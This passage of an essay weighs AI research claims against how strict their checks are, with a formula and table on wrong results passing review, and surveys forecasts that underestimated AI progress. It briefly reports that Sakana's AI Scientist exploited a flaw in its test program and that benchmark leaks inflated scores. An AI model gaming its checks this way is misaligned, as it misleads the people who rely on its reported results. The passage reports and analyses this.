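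Comparing claims about the same model separates the two explanations to some extent. Claude Opus 4.8 designed some of the proteins, and 22.6% of its designs bound when it worked on all the targets at once. It also wrote the two research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected, and its score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 14 points when Cursor closed the leaks. Its ability was the same in all three cases, but the tasks and the checks differed. Using a recent model didn't settle the ART dispute either, because no quick test can show who first noticed a pattern. Claims about GPT-4, a model from 2023, held up when the check was good, as with the compounds that ChemCrow's robot produced.

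But when the check stays the same, the model matters a great deal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave several models the same 68 open problems, chosen in advance, with $300 for each attempt and formal verification of every solution. Only the newest model solved any, with a success rate of 3%. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a related bound. Lean's standard for accepting a proof was the same in August as in November.

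The two explanations therefore answer different questions. Let *a* be the share of a system's candidate results that are right, and *f* the fraction of wrong results that slip past the check. If every right result passes, then

share of announced results that are right = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

| | Half of wrong results pass | One in ten passes | One in a thousand passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of candidates are right | 6% | 24% | 97% |
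| 30% of candidates are right | 46% | 81% | 99.8% |

The Automated Reviewer that Sakana used for The AI Scientist's papers is close to the first column, since it accepted about half of the papers it should have rejected. With a check that weak, more than half of the announcements are wrong even when the model is right ten times as often as the weaker one. With a strict check, the weaker model's announcements are reliable, but there are few of them, and a better model would produce more.

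A check has to be decisive as well as easy to run. Sakana's test program was easy to run, but it had a flaw, which the system's search found. Checkable claims may also survive partly because they assert less. A Lean proof establishes one exact statement, whereas "automates scientific research" could mean many things. The protein result is also only a few months old, and critics took longer than that to discredit some earlier claims.

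### What forecasters expected

Despite these many corrections, the record of forecasts suggests that people have underestimated AI progress as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. Things they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18.

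Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones but were still too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved less than a month after Todd's review.

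Some of this evidence has the weaknesses of any benchmark score, but leakage can't explain a new proof. The choice of forecasts also matters. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 16% of that benchmark's tasks, which may explain some of the shortfall.

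A company can overstate a result that forecasters underestimated. Suppose a model's true score rises from 20% to 60% in a year, when forecasters had expected 35%, and the company announces its best run, at 68%. The company has overstated the score by 8 points, and the forecasters underestimated it by 25.

Similarly, anyone who took the correction of OpenAI's Erdős claim as proof that AI could not solve open problems was wrong within three months.
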